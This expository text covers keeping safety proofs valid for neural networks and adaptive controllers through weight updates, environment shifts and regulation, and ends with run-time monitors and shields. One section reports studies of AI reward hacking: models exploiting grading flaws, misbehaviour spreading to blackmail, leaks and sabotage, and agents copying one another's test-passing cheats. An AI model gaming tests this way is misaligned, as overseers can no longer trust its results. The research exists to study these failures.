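A design-time proof shows that the network N with parameters θ, operating in the environment model E, satisfies the specification φ. If the proof is correct, that statement will always be true, but it stops being useful when the deployed system's parameters change, when its environment behaves in a way that E rules out, or when people need the system to meet a different requirement.

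Some changes to the surroundings or the requirement leave a proof valid. A proof that something bad never happens still holds if the surroundings behave in only some of the ways E allows, and a proof of a strong requirement also covers any weaker one. A stronger requirement needs a new proof, and the same network may not meet it. For example, the one-neuron braking rule would fail if a higher top speed meant the car had to brake for obstacles up to 70 metres away instead of 60.

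Changes to the parameters are harder to judge. De Niz (2020) points out in *Runtime-Assurance for AI* that the computation itself changes while a continual learner is in service.

### Moving a single weight

The braking rule shows how little has to change. With its weight written as w, the score is

s(d) = 1 − ReLU(w·d − 1)

where d is the distance in hundreds of metres, and the car brakes if the score is at least 0.7. The proof used w = 2 and covered every distance up to 0.6. With that weight, the car also brakes for obstacles between 60 and 65 metres away, which the specification doesn't require.

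Suppose passengers complain about this early braking, and the car learns from their complaints. Each complaint becomes a training example that calls for a lower score at about 65 metres, and the training procedure lowers it by raising w. By the time w reaches 2.6, the scores are:

| Distance | Score with w = 2 | Score with w = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 1.00, brakes | 0.70, brakes |
| 55 m | 0.90, brakes | 0.57, does not brake |
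| 60 m | 0.80, brakes | 0.44, does not brake |
| 65 m | 0.70, brakes | 0.31, does not brake |

The complaints stop, but the car no longer brakes when an obstacle is between 50 and 60 metres away. If it is travelling at 30 metres per second and needs the full 60 metres to stop, it starts braking 10 metres too late and hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second.

A smaller update, from w = 2 to w = 2.1, would have been safe. The car would no longer brake at 65 metres, but it would still brake at every distance up to 60. The requirement holds as long as w is at most 13/6, or about 2.167, so an increase of 0.2 violates it. The original proof does not show this limit because it uses w = 2 from the first step.

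### Forgetting

No complaint concerned obstacles at 55 metres, but the behaviour there changed because one weight sets the score at every distance beyond the point where the neuron switches on. Larger networks have the same problem because many weights contribute to many tasks, so an update that improves one task can spoil another. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) calls this catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a learning system to lose earlier information when it learns something new, and lists it among the main risks of letting a network's weights change in service. A car that learns all summer might lose some of its skill on snow, while tests on the summer's data would show only improvement.

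Good performance can even make a controller's learned estimates less accurate. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues describe this problem in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, for controllers that learn how an aircraft responds to its control surfaces. Once the aircraft is flying smoothly, the controller's commands hardly vary, so the data contain little except sensor noise. If learning continues, the algorithm fits the noise, and its estimates of the aircraft's response tend towards zero. Engineers can switch learning off at such times or add small deliberate disturbances to the commands, but Jacklin and colleagues warn that these fixes are very difficult to verify.

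In language models, the side effects of training can reach much further. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers named "emergent misalignment".

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), reports a similar effect from reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The models learned reward hacking, earning high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading. Once more than 2% of attempts in a training step were successful hacks, measures of misbehaviour rose in all the evaluations at the same time. The evaluations included ordinary chat questions, scenarios where the model could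 blackmail someone or leak data, and a test of whether it would sabotage work in a programming tool. Two publicly released Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misalignment on the same evaluations.

When one line in the training instructions told the model that reward hacking was acceptable, learning to hack did not lead to wider misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary, quotes the researchers' hypothesis that the model had learned from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so learning to cheat brought on the rest, and that the added line broke this association. The commentary argues that the added line does not fix the problem, because its effect depends on the wording of a prompt.

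The experiments undermine the natural shortcut of repeating only the checks that concern the new training data, although no proof lapsed, because nobody had proved anything about these models. Someone who knows the braking rule's formula can work out which distances an update will affect, but nobody can yet work out in the same way which of a language model's behaviors an update will affect.

### When the surroundings change around a frozen system

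A frozen system keeps its parameters, but it can still move outside the environment model. Distribution shift means that the inputs in service differ from those in the training or test data, either in kind or in how often each kind occurs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, express a network's error rate as

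G = Σ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] · p(x)

The sum runs over all inputs x. The bracket equals 1 when the network's answer N(x) differs from the correct answer f(x), and 0 otherwise. The last factor, p(x), is the probability that x occurs in use.

G depends on p as well as on the network. Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of daytime pictures and 20% of night-time pictures. If 5% of its pictures are taken at night, its overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or just under 2%. If the operator then adds a night service and the night-time share rises to half, the error rate rises to 10.5%, even though the network's weights have not changed.

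TaxiNet's drop in accuracy between bright and dark images was a shift of this kind. Goodman and colleagues measured a steeper drop in a much simpler task, as part of a US Navy project on tracking aircraft on carrier decks. They trained a small network to recognise digits using 80 images, each 28 by 28 pixels, of digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees. In a test on 1,000 images, the network recognised every digit rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, just outside its training range, but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees.

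The perfect score at 10 to 20 degrees shows that inputs outside the training range don't always cause errors. How far a network can safely go beyond that range depends on the task and the network, so the limit for a ship's cameras can't be inferred from a toy experiment with digits. A proof about digits between 0 and 10 degrees would not cover digits beyond 10 degrees or images from a ship's cameras.

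### Changes in memory, context and tools

A language-model agent's behaviour can change as its memory grows or as it receives messages from other agents, even if its weights and physical surroundings stay the same. New tools can also change its behaviour by adding actions that the specification may not mention. For example, a specification that limits only where a drone may fly does not restrict a newly installed skill for dropping parcels.

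Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how strongly an agent's context can affect its behaviour. The study ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six commercial models with fixed weights. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote such code to pass the faulty test.

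Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, where each could open a record of the code that its teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted the cheats and rejected correct code. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

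| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The grading instructions also affected cheating. When they said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated without having seen another agent do so. Without that statement, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

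Rejecting a cheat did not reliably prevent later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests two explanations: agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, and the record shows them a method they might not have found alone.

The behaviour seems to depend mainly on what is in the agent's context. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When the second problem went to a new agent that had only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

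Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw unlabelled submissions from six neighbours. After Vaid planted one cheater, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

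Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, most agents used a single model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a team of drones would break a rule. But they show that a developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone could record a violation rate of 7% and then deploy the same weights in a team where nearly every agent broke the same rule.

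The shared record is an input, so a proof that covered every possible record would still apply. Nobody has such a proof for a large language model. Evidence about these agents comes from tests in particular contexts, and it is no longer reliable when the agents meet different kinds of contexts.

### NASA's F-15 with learning flight controls

NASA faced the problem of changing weights in its Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which used a heavily modified F-15 fighter to test whether neural networks could keep a damaged aircraft controllable. The networks handled low-level control and a pilot made the decisions, but changing weights create the same difficulty for proof in a decision-maker that learns.

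In the first version of the system, according to SpaceNews, a pre-trained network held the aircraft's expected responses, another algorithm estimated its actual responses in flight, and a second network learned the differences between the two. The second version dropped the estimation step. According to *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, it reduced the error between the desired and actual response without needing to identify the cause.

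Three small networks, for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections to a conventional controller. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the rule by which they learned. In simplified notation, each weight W changed at the rate

−G (e·x + L·|e|·W)

where x is the input that the weight multiplies and e is a signal that grows with the error. G sets the speed of learning, and L pulls large weights back towards zero. The computer repeated this calculation 80 times a second, but ignored errors no larger than those that fairly aggressive flying produces in an undamaged aircraft.

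Engineers could prove before the flights that this rule keeps both the tracking error and the weights bounded, even though they could not know what the weights would be. Larson, Burken and colleagues report the proof in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. It uses a method due to the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, in which the analyst finds a quantity similar to energy that grows with the errors, then shows that learning and motion together cannot make it increase without limit.

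A proof about the learning process still holds however the weights change, but its conclusion is weaker. Jacklin and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't give the size of the error bound or the time the system needs to get within it. The error could be bounded at 1 degree, which is useful to a pilot, or at 40 degrees, which is not. They also note that the aviation software standard of the time required software in service to behave as it had during verification, which is hard to show for a controller designed to change.

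The team therefore monitored the system in flight. A limiter capped the networks' commands when the commands changed too much too quickly, and signalled the networks to stop learning. If the excess lasted more than a fraction of a second, conventional control took over. In a simulated fault that sent a sudden full pitch command, simpler limits let the aircraft reach about 10.5 g, while this limiter held it to about 2.3 g. Engineers on the ground watched the networks' weights on live charts. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues also developed a tool to calculate a confidence interval for the networks' output. In simulation, the interval widened sharply after a failure and narrowed as the network adapted.

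In 2006, the team switched the networks on in flight and simulated two kinds of damage. One changed the movement of the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, to make the aircraft less stable. The other locked one side of the horizontal tail. Two pilots flew in formation and tracked a target aircraft, with the networks on and off. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report mixed results in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. With the canard fault, the networks generally improved handling in pitch, but the fault was milder than the simulator had predicted, so there was less to correct.

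With the tail locked, the networks reduced some of the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll but made the aircraft more prone to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response fall out of step and reinforce each other. In one tracking task, a pilot's rating for this tendency in pitch rose from 2 to 5 with the networks on, where 1 means no tendency. Bomben and colleagues also wrote that the system had needed a lot of tuning in the simulator, which they saw as contradicting the promise that it would cope with unforeseen failures.

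Later flights with larger canard faults showed a clearer benefit. Bosworth measured the phase margin, which indicates how much extra lag the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The canard setting is 1 in normal flight, and negative values make the canards move the wrong way:

| Canard setting | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
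| −1.0 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.5 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

The 46.3-degree margin applies to an averaged version of the system. The standard method of calculating a margin assumes fixed weights, so Bosworth used their average values during a test manoeuvre, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. When the pilot repeated the manoeuvre, the weights kept changing, and one of them hit its programmed limit. The aircraft then followed the desired response more closely, but its margin against fast oscillations had shrunk. Bosworth warns that further learning of this kind could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate. The learning rule reduced tracking error without measuring stability margin, so it could keep improving tracking while the margin shrank.

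### Whether freezing the system avoids the problem

Most deployed systems are frozen. Among certified aircraft, the F-15's difficulties with weights that change in service are likely to be rare, because the first aviation standard for machine learning will exclude systems that keep learning in service. Many applications also do not need them. Jacklin and colleagues recommend learning control only where nobody can predict how the system will behave, for example after damage. Elsewhere, engineers can calculate several sets of control settings in advance and let the computer switch between them according to speed and altitude. They can analyse every set before the first flight, although none may suit a situation they did not foresee.

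But frozen systems receive updates. Bensalem and colleagues describe the engineering of learned components as iterative and aimed at continuous improvement. Each new version has new parameters, and the old proof does not cover them, whether the weights changed during a drive or in a data centre overnight. For a small network, repeating the proof may be practical. The proof for HorizontalCAS took 227 hours of processor time, and a manufacturer could repeat it for every release, though the new network might fail verification. Repeating months of physical trials for every release is much less practical.

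Updates have a great advantage over learning in service, because the manufacturer knows when they happen and can withhold a version until the checks are complete. Changes in the surroundings come without notice, and they affect frozen systems at least as much as learning ones. Learning may not be enough to cope with these changes. In the digit experiments, retraining during operation let the system handle a wider range of rotations when the images changed slowly, but made no significant difference when they changed quickly.

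The operator of a frozen system may also have no direct way to see the change. Goodman and colleagues point out that a system cannot measure its accuracy on live data, because nobody has supplied the correct answers. A network that has started to misread one picture in ten still produces outputs in the same format, and often with the same apparent confidence, as when the proof applied.

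## Keeping evidence valid when a system is updated

An engineer who updates a verified system can repeat the proof for each new version, reuse part of the old proof, or rely on a proof about the learning process that holds whatever the system learns. All three are practical for some systems, but each depends on assumptions that an update or a change in the system's surroundings can break.

### Verifying every version

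The most direct approach is to freeze the system, train a new version separately, and run the verifier on it with the same specification and environment model. The manufacturer releases the new version only if the proof succeeds. If the verifier finds a counterexample, engineers can add it to the training data, retrain, and repeat the whole check.

This works for any change to the network, even a completely new architecture. The computing time is often acceptable. The proof for HorizontalCAS would take less than four hours if shared evenly among 64 processors. But the method works only for networks that a verifier can handle, which rules out large language models and most networks that process camera images. It also delays repairs, because if engineers discover a dangerous fault, every vehicle in service keeps it until a corrected version passes.

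### How far a weight can move

A proof that covers a range of weights makes it unnecessary to check each version inside that range. The braking rule calculates the score

s(d) = 1 − ReLU(w·d − 1)

and the car must brake, which requires a score of at least 0.7, at every distance d from 0 to 0.6. The permitted weights follow in three steps:

1. The score is at least 0.7 exactly when ReLU(w·d − 1) is at most 0.3.
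2. This is true exactly when w·d is at most 1.3.
3. If w is not negative, w·d is largest at d = 0.6, so the requirement holds at every distance exactly when 0.6w is at most 1.3.

The requirement therefore holds for every w from 0 to 13/6 (about 2.17). An update that keeps w in this range needs no new proof, whatever data or training procedure produced it.

Passengers' complaints about braking at 65 metres raised the weight w to 2.6. If the software had capped w at 2.16, the score would have been 0.704 at 60 metres and 0.596 at 65 metres. The car would still have braked at 60 metres, as it had to, but not at 65 metres, where passengers objected.

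Some values of w in the range make the car useless. At w = 0, for example, the score is always 1, so the car brakes at every distance and never moves. If the specification also required the car not to brake for obstacles 100 metres or more away, the range would run from just above 1.3 to 13/6.

When several numbers can change, their limits depend on one another. Suppose the bias of −1 can also change, and call it b. The requirement becomes 0.6w + b ≤ 0.3. The original values give 0.2, so changes to w and b can together add at most 0.1. Separate upper limits of 2.08 for w and −0.95 for b are safe, because together they give 0.298. But these limits also exclude some safe updates, such as w = 2.15 with b still at −1.

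*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far the weights of a whole network can change while the network still provably meets a requirement. The method gives each weight an interval around its current value and applies bound propagation to these intervals, whereas an ordinary verifier applies it to ranges of inputs. An optimiser widens the intervals as far as it can while the resulting bounds on the network's outputs still meet the requirement. Later training can use any data and any algorithm, as long as the software checks for weights that have left their intervals and moves each one back to the nearest end.

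Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues require a minimum average accuracy on an earlier task, which is weaker than requiring a property to hold for every input. They estimate this accuracy from a sample and allow for sampling error. With 10,000 independent examples, their formula subtracts about 1.5 percentage points from the measured accuracy at 99% confidence. The bounds become looser in deeper networks, and the early layers can end up almost frozen. In their experiments with language models and a pre-trained image network, they retrained only a final linear layer.

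A certified region can be too restrictive for the system to learn anything new. In one test with handwritten digits, a system confined to a region calculated without regard to the next task reached only 20% accuracy on that task. When the researchers used some of the next task's data to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 73%.

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the same idea to software that chooses actions. In one experiment, an agent crosses a frozen lake, represented by a four-by-four grid, without falling into a hole. An engineer supplies a function that labels an action unsafe in a given square if it could lead into a hole at the next step. Every set of weights in the certified region makes the agent choose a safe action in every square where an unsafe one exists. The researchers then moved the holes and trained the agent on the new lake.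 It learned to reach the goal there under all three training methods, but its behaviour on the old lake differed:

| Training on the new lake | Risky squares where the agent still chose safely on the old lake | Attempts on the old lake that avoided every hole | Attempts on the old lake that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% | 0% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 94% | 60% | 30% |
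| Weights kept in the certified region | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The figures are averages over ten training runs. The certified region guarantees only that the agent avoids the holes in the old lake, not that it avoids the new holes or reaches the goal. The guarantee requires a label for every action in every square, which engineers can supply for a small grid but not for a city street.

### Reusing the steps of an old proof

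If an update falls outside the certified region, or if nobody has calculated one, the new network needs its own proof, but the verifier can reuse work from the old proof. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool called IVAN that stores the case splits from the old proof and starts the new one from them.

The two-neuron network for |x| shows how this helps. Its output had to stay below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1, and simple interval bounds proved this only after a split at zero. Suppose an update changes the network to 1.1·ReLU(x) + 0.9·ReLU(−x). A verifier that starts from scratch calculates a bound of 2 for the whole region, splits at zero, and gets bounds of 0.9 and 1.1 for the two halves. A verifier that reuses the stored split goes directly to the halves and saves one of the three calculations. It still calculates both bounds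 with the new weights, so an unsuitable split can waste time but cannot make the proof wrong.

IVAN also discards splits that did little to tighten the old bounds and gives priority to those that helped most. Ugare and colleagues tested it mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers, a common way to make a network faster. The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu prototype. In the best case, the time for one property fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Larger changes to the weights reduced the advantage. When the researchers randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as a fresh proof on five image networks, but at 10% it was slower on four of the five.

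They also prove how much the last layer can change before the old splits stop working. For a network with one output and one value entering the last layer, the permitted change is the margin by which the old proof succeeded, divided by the largest value that can enter that layer. In the original braking rule, the margin is 0.1 and ReLU(2d − 1) is at most 0.2, so its weight can change by up to 0.5. At that limit, the lowest score is 1 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.7.

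Another option is to bound the difference between the old and new networks' outputs, as the tool ReluDiff does. When w rises from 2 to 2.1, the braking score falls by at most 0.06 at any distance up to 60 metres. The old proof showed a score of at least 0.8, so the new score is at least 0.74 and the requirement still holds.

A verifier can reuse bounds from the middle of a network if the later layers have not changed. The last step of the braking rule turns any value from 0 to 0.3 into a score of at least 0.7. Once a verifier has proved this, it only has to check that an updated first step never produces more than 0.3, which is how the range for w was found above. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calls such a stored bound a template. It measures how much time templates save when a verifier runs many related checks on one unchanged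 network, so its figures are only a rough guide to the time they would save after an update.

An existing method that always used templates in the same layers made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on some networks but slowed it by up to 14% on others, where the verifier spent time on comparisons that seldom succeeded. Much of this difference came from how the networks had been trained. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, tries the templates on 200 sample questions and drops them if they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing method.

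Some results from an old proof become false when the weights change. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores "conflicts", combinations of neuron states that the verifier has ruled out. In the original |x| network, for example, the two neurons are never both positive. If an update changes the second neuron to ReLU(−x + 0.1), both neurons equal 0.05 at x = 0.05, and a verifier that relied on the old conflict would skip a case that can occur. The method therefore reuses conflicts only for the same network and for questions no broader than the original, and it achieves speed-ups of up to 1.9 times. This could help an operator who restricts a drone to lower speeds without retraining it, but not a manufacturer who retrains the network.

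### Proofs about the learning rule

A proof about the learning rule can cover every value the weights could take in service. Control engineers have such proofs for adaptive controllers, including the one on NASA's F-15.

Let x be an aircraft's deviation from the pitch the pilot wants. Without any correction, x changes at the rate a·x, where a is an unknown number that may depend on damage. The controller applies a correction of −k·x and adjusts k as it flies:

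rate of change of x = (a − k)·x

rate of change of k = γ·x²

The positive number γ sets the speed of learning. The correction grows stronger for as long as any deviation remains. To prove that this works, an analyst defines

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2γ)

The first term of V changes at the rate (a − k)·x² and the second at (k − a − 1)·x², so V changes at the rate −x². V therefore never increases, so neither x nor k can grow without limit. The deviation must also die away, because otherwise V would eventually become negative, which is impossible for a sum of squares. The unknown a appears in the proof but not in the controller, so the result holds for any value of a.

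The proof assumes that the aircraft obeys the first equation exactly, and several ordinary events violate this:

- **A steady disturbance.** If a constant wind keeps x away from zero, k goes on growing without limit. A term that pulls large weights back, like the one on the F-15, prevents this, but the deviation then need not die away.
- **A delay.** Suppose a is zero and the correction takes effect 0.1 seconds late. The aircraft becomes unstable once k exceeds about 15.7, and nothing in the learning rule keeps k below that value.
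- **A reversed control.** If damage makes the correction push the wrong way, a larger k makes the deviation grow faster, and the rule responds by increasing k again.

Engineers can extend the proof to disturbances and delays of known maximum size, but not to effects that nobody has anticipated. The method also needs a quantity, such as x, that the system should drive to zero. An autopilot has one, but software that decides whether to taxi usually does not.

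Safe policy improvement has a more modest aim that suits decision-makers better. It limits how much worse a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, can be than the one already in use:

J(new) ≥ J(old) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

J is the average total reward, ζ is the largest loss the operator will tolerate, and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee is wrong. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026), the system keeps a set of models of its surroundings that are all consistent with the data so far, and it accepts a new policy only if that policy is good enough under all of them.

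Suppose a warehouse robot has completed 950 of 1,000 deliveries along the main corridor and all ten of its attempts along a shortcut. At 95% confidence, the corridor's true success rate could be as high as about 96% and the shortcut's as low as 74%, so the robot keeps using the corridor. If it accepts no drop in success rate, it needs about 75 successes in a row on the shortcut before it can switch.

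Delgrange acknowledges that these methods need a lot of data and do not scale to large problems. The guarantee is only relative to the old policy, so a robot that used to hit a shelf once a day may keep doing so. Because J is an average, faster deliveries can make up for extra collisions unless the reward penalizes collisions heavily enough.

Anisimov and colleagues describe a related method, SPoRt, which limits how much more likely the new policy is to choose any action than the old one was. If no action becomes more than 1.1 times as likely at any step, a ten-step sequence can become at most 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as likely, so a violation rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.26%. Over 100 steps, the factor is nearly 14,000 and the limit on the violation rate is above 100%, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

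### Open environments

All these methods assume that the environment stays the same in some respect. A fresh proof, a reused proof and a certified range of weights all rely on the old environment model. The stability proof relies on a fixed form of equation, and safe policy improvement relies on data from an environment like the one the system will meet next. These assumptions fail in an open environment, where new kinds of objects, behaviour and tasks can appear.

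Delgrange therefore proposes that agents learn a model of their environment and verify it as they go. The model would be simple enough for a model checker, and the agent would estimate how far the model's predictions could be from reality. The checker would test the agent's policy on the model, allowing for that error. If the safety margin became too small, the agent would reject the latest update, collect more data or refine the model.

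In Delgrange's example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts the route is safe, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because the model has too little data about it. If a corridor is blocked, a language model would revise the specification and write a new model of the warehouse in the language of a model checker such as PRISM. If the checker found counterexamples, it would return them and the language model would try again.

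This is a research agenda, and no complete system exists. Delgrange notes that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume the data stay the same, which is untrue of an agent that keeps changing its behaviour. The plan to let a language model revise the specification is also risky. If a corridor is blocked, the model could reasonably drop the requirement to use it, but it could also drop the requirement to avoid workers, which would make the proof easier but the agent less safe. People would have to decide which requirements the agent may never change.

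### What regulators require

Aviation regulators mostly rely on verifying each version of a system. In its roadmap, the FAA expects this for frozen systems, which it calls "learned AI". Unmanned Airspace reports that if the surroundings of such a system change, the FAA would handle this through the programme it uses to keep conventional designs safe in service. According to the roadmap, data from service are valuable because they show how urgently a fault needs correcting, but a manufacturer cannot release updates faster than it can show them to be safe.

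*FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports the FAA's warning that learning AI, which keeps changing in service, may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile. *Static vs. Dynamic*, on the aviation blog flyingforaliving, reports that the FAA expects safety assurance for such systems to remain in a discovery phase for more than three years. Assuring the safety of frozen systems is not straightforward either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning in aircraft with confidence.

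The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has taken a similar position. Its March 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team, and only if the model is frozen when EASA approves it. EASA plans to address greater autonomy later. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA anticipates fully autonomous airliners around 2050 in its roadmap, and that both agencies update their roadmaps as the technology advances.

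The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers obtain approval for some changes in advance. Under its December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended modifications, how they will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without a new application. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues interpret the FDA's earlier principles as requiring proof of safety before any update, and suggest certified regions of weights as a way to provide it. The 2024 guidance is less strict, because the manufacturer sets the tests and pass marks in advance and then tests each update before release. A mathematical guarantee would therefore be stronger evidence than the plan requires.

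The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a similar idea for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment. For example, the provider could document a permitted range for each weight.

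The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs distort its own future inputs. For example, a security drone that patrols mainly where it has already found intruders collects little evidence about other areas. Most of these rules do not apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles, which the Act leaves to sector-specific legislation.

### Approval that continues in service

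Even with advance plans, the regulator still makes its main decision before the system enters service. In *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) proposed moving part of certification to run time. Certification would rest on an explicit argument with goals and evidence, now usually called a safety case, rather than on compliance with a standard. Run-time verification could then supply some of the evidence.

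A braking system that keeps learning shows how this could work. At design time, engineers prove that the car brakes at every distance up to 60 metres if w lies between 0 and 13/6. After each update in service, a small program checks that w is still in range. Together, the proof and the check establish the requirement for the current weights, even though nobody knew their values when the car left the factory. The approach works less well for assumptions that the car cannot easily check. The car can read its weights exactly, but it has no comparable way to detect whether its sensors have missed an obstacle.

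Under dynamic certification, the regulator approves particular uses of a system in particular contexts and revises the list as evidence accumulates, much as drug regulators first allow a medicine for limited use and later extend it. For example, a delivery drone that must land wherever it is if it loses its radio connection might share an area with a ground delivery robot. Engineers first model the two machines and calculate how the chance of the drone landing on the robot depends on how often the connection fails. They then test the drone under close control, perhaps in an industrial park with little traffic, and look for conditions in which it fails. Finally, the drone enters supervised service for the uses and places that the evidence supports.

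If the connection fails more often in service than the model assumed, the engineers correct the model, and the regulator can withdraw permission for the affected routes while leaving the others open. Adjusting approval in this way suits systems that change, but the regulator needs enough staff and data to keep reviewing them. It also exposes the public to a system whose limits are still under investigation, so early approvals must be restricted to contexts where a failure would do little harm.

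## Monitors, shields and fallback controllers at run time

Run-time verification checks a system while it operates. *Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) describes the task as deciding whether one execution belongs to the set of valid ones. Checking one execution is much easier than checking every possible one, and it works the same way whether or not learning has changed the decision-maker. Because detecting a violation does not prevent it, engineers combine monitors with shields, which block dangerous actions, or with simpler controllers that can take over.

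### From a formula to a monitor

A valve on a water tank wears out if it switches too often, so its specification might require each new setting to last at least three seconds. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write half of this requirement as

□ ((open ∧ X closed) ⇒ (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

where X means "one second later". If the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed for the two seconds after that. The other half swaps "open" and "closed".

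Software can translate such formulas into an automaton, a machine that changes state each time it reads an event. The automaton for the valve needs six ordinary states: open for one second, two, or three or more, and closed for the same durations. A seventh state means "violated". If a valve that has long been closed produces the readings open, open, closed, the machine moves to "open for one second", then to "open for two seconds". The third reading shows that the valve has closed too early, so the machine enters "violated" and stays there. The machine stores only its current state, so its memory use stays constant however long it runs.

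### Checking what a proof assumed

A monitor can also check the assumptions behind a design-time proof. *Verifying autonomous systems* gives the example of a cruise-control agent. When the model checker AJPF allowed every combination of inputs, it needed 4,906 states and 32 minutes to prove a property about braking. When the analysts assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, the proof needed 1,677 states and about eight minutes.

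The analysts wrote the assumptions in a notation that software can translate into both the environment model and a run-time monitor, so the monitor checks exactly what the proof assumed. To test the monitor, they removed a feature that let the agent override a driver who accelerated dangerously. After that, the program satisfied the property only under the assumptions. They ran it in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time, and the monitor correctly reported the broken assumption. The article leaves open what the car should do next. It could record the event, hand control to a person or enter a fail-safe mode.

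### Blocking actions in advance

The valve monitor reports a violation only once it has happened, which is too late if the violation is a crash. A shield has to plan ahead. The tank that Alshiekh and colleagues use holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. Software computes the shield by solving a game between the system and its environment:

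1. It combines the automaton for the specification with a simplified model of the tank, which gives a game with 602 states.
2. In each state, the environment picks any water level that the model allows, and the system then picks a valve setting.
3. The software discards every state that violates the specification. It then discards every state from which the environment could force the game into a discarded state, and repeats this until no more states drop out.
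4. In each remaining state, the shield permits only those actions that are certain to lead to another remaining state.

The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres while nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level could reach 99, which is acceptable, but from 94 it could reach 100, which is not. The 93-litre limit follows from the capacity, the flow rates and the three-second rule, and does not appear in any formula in the specification.

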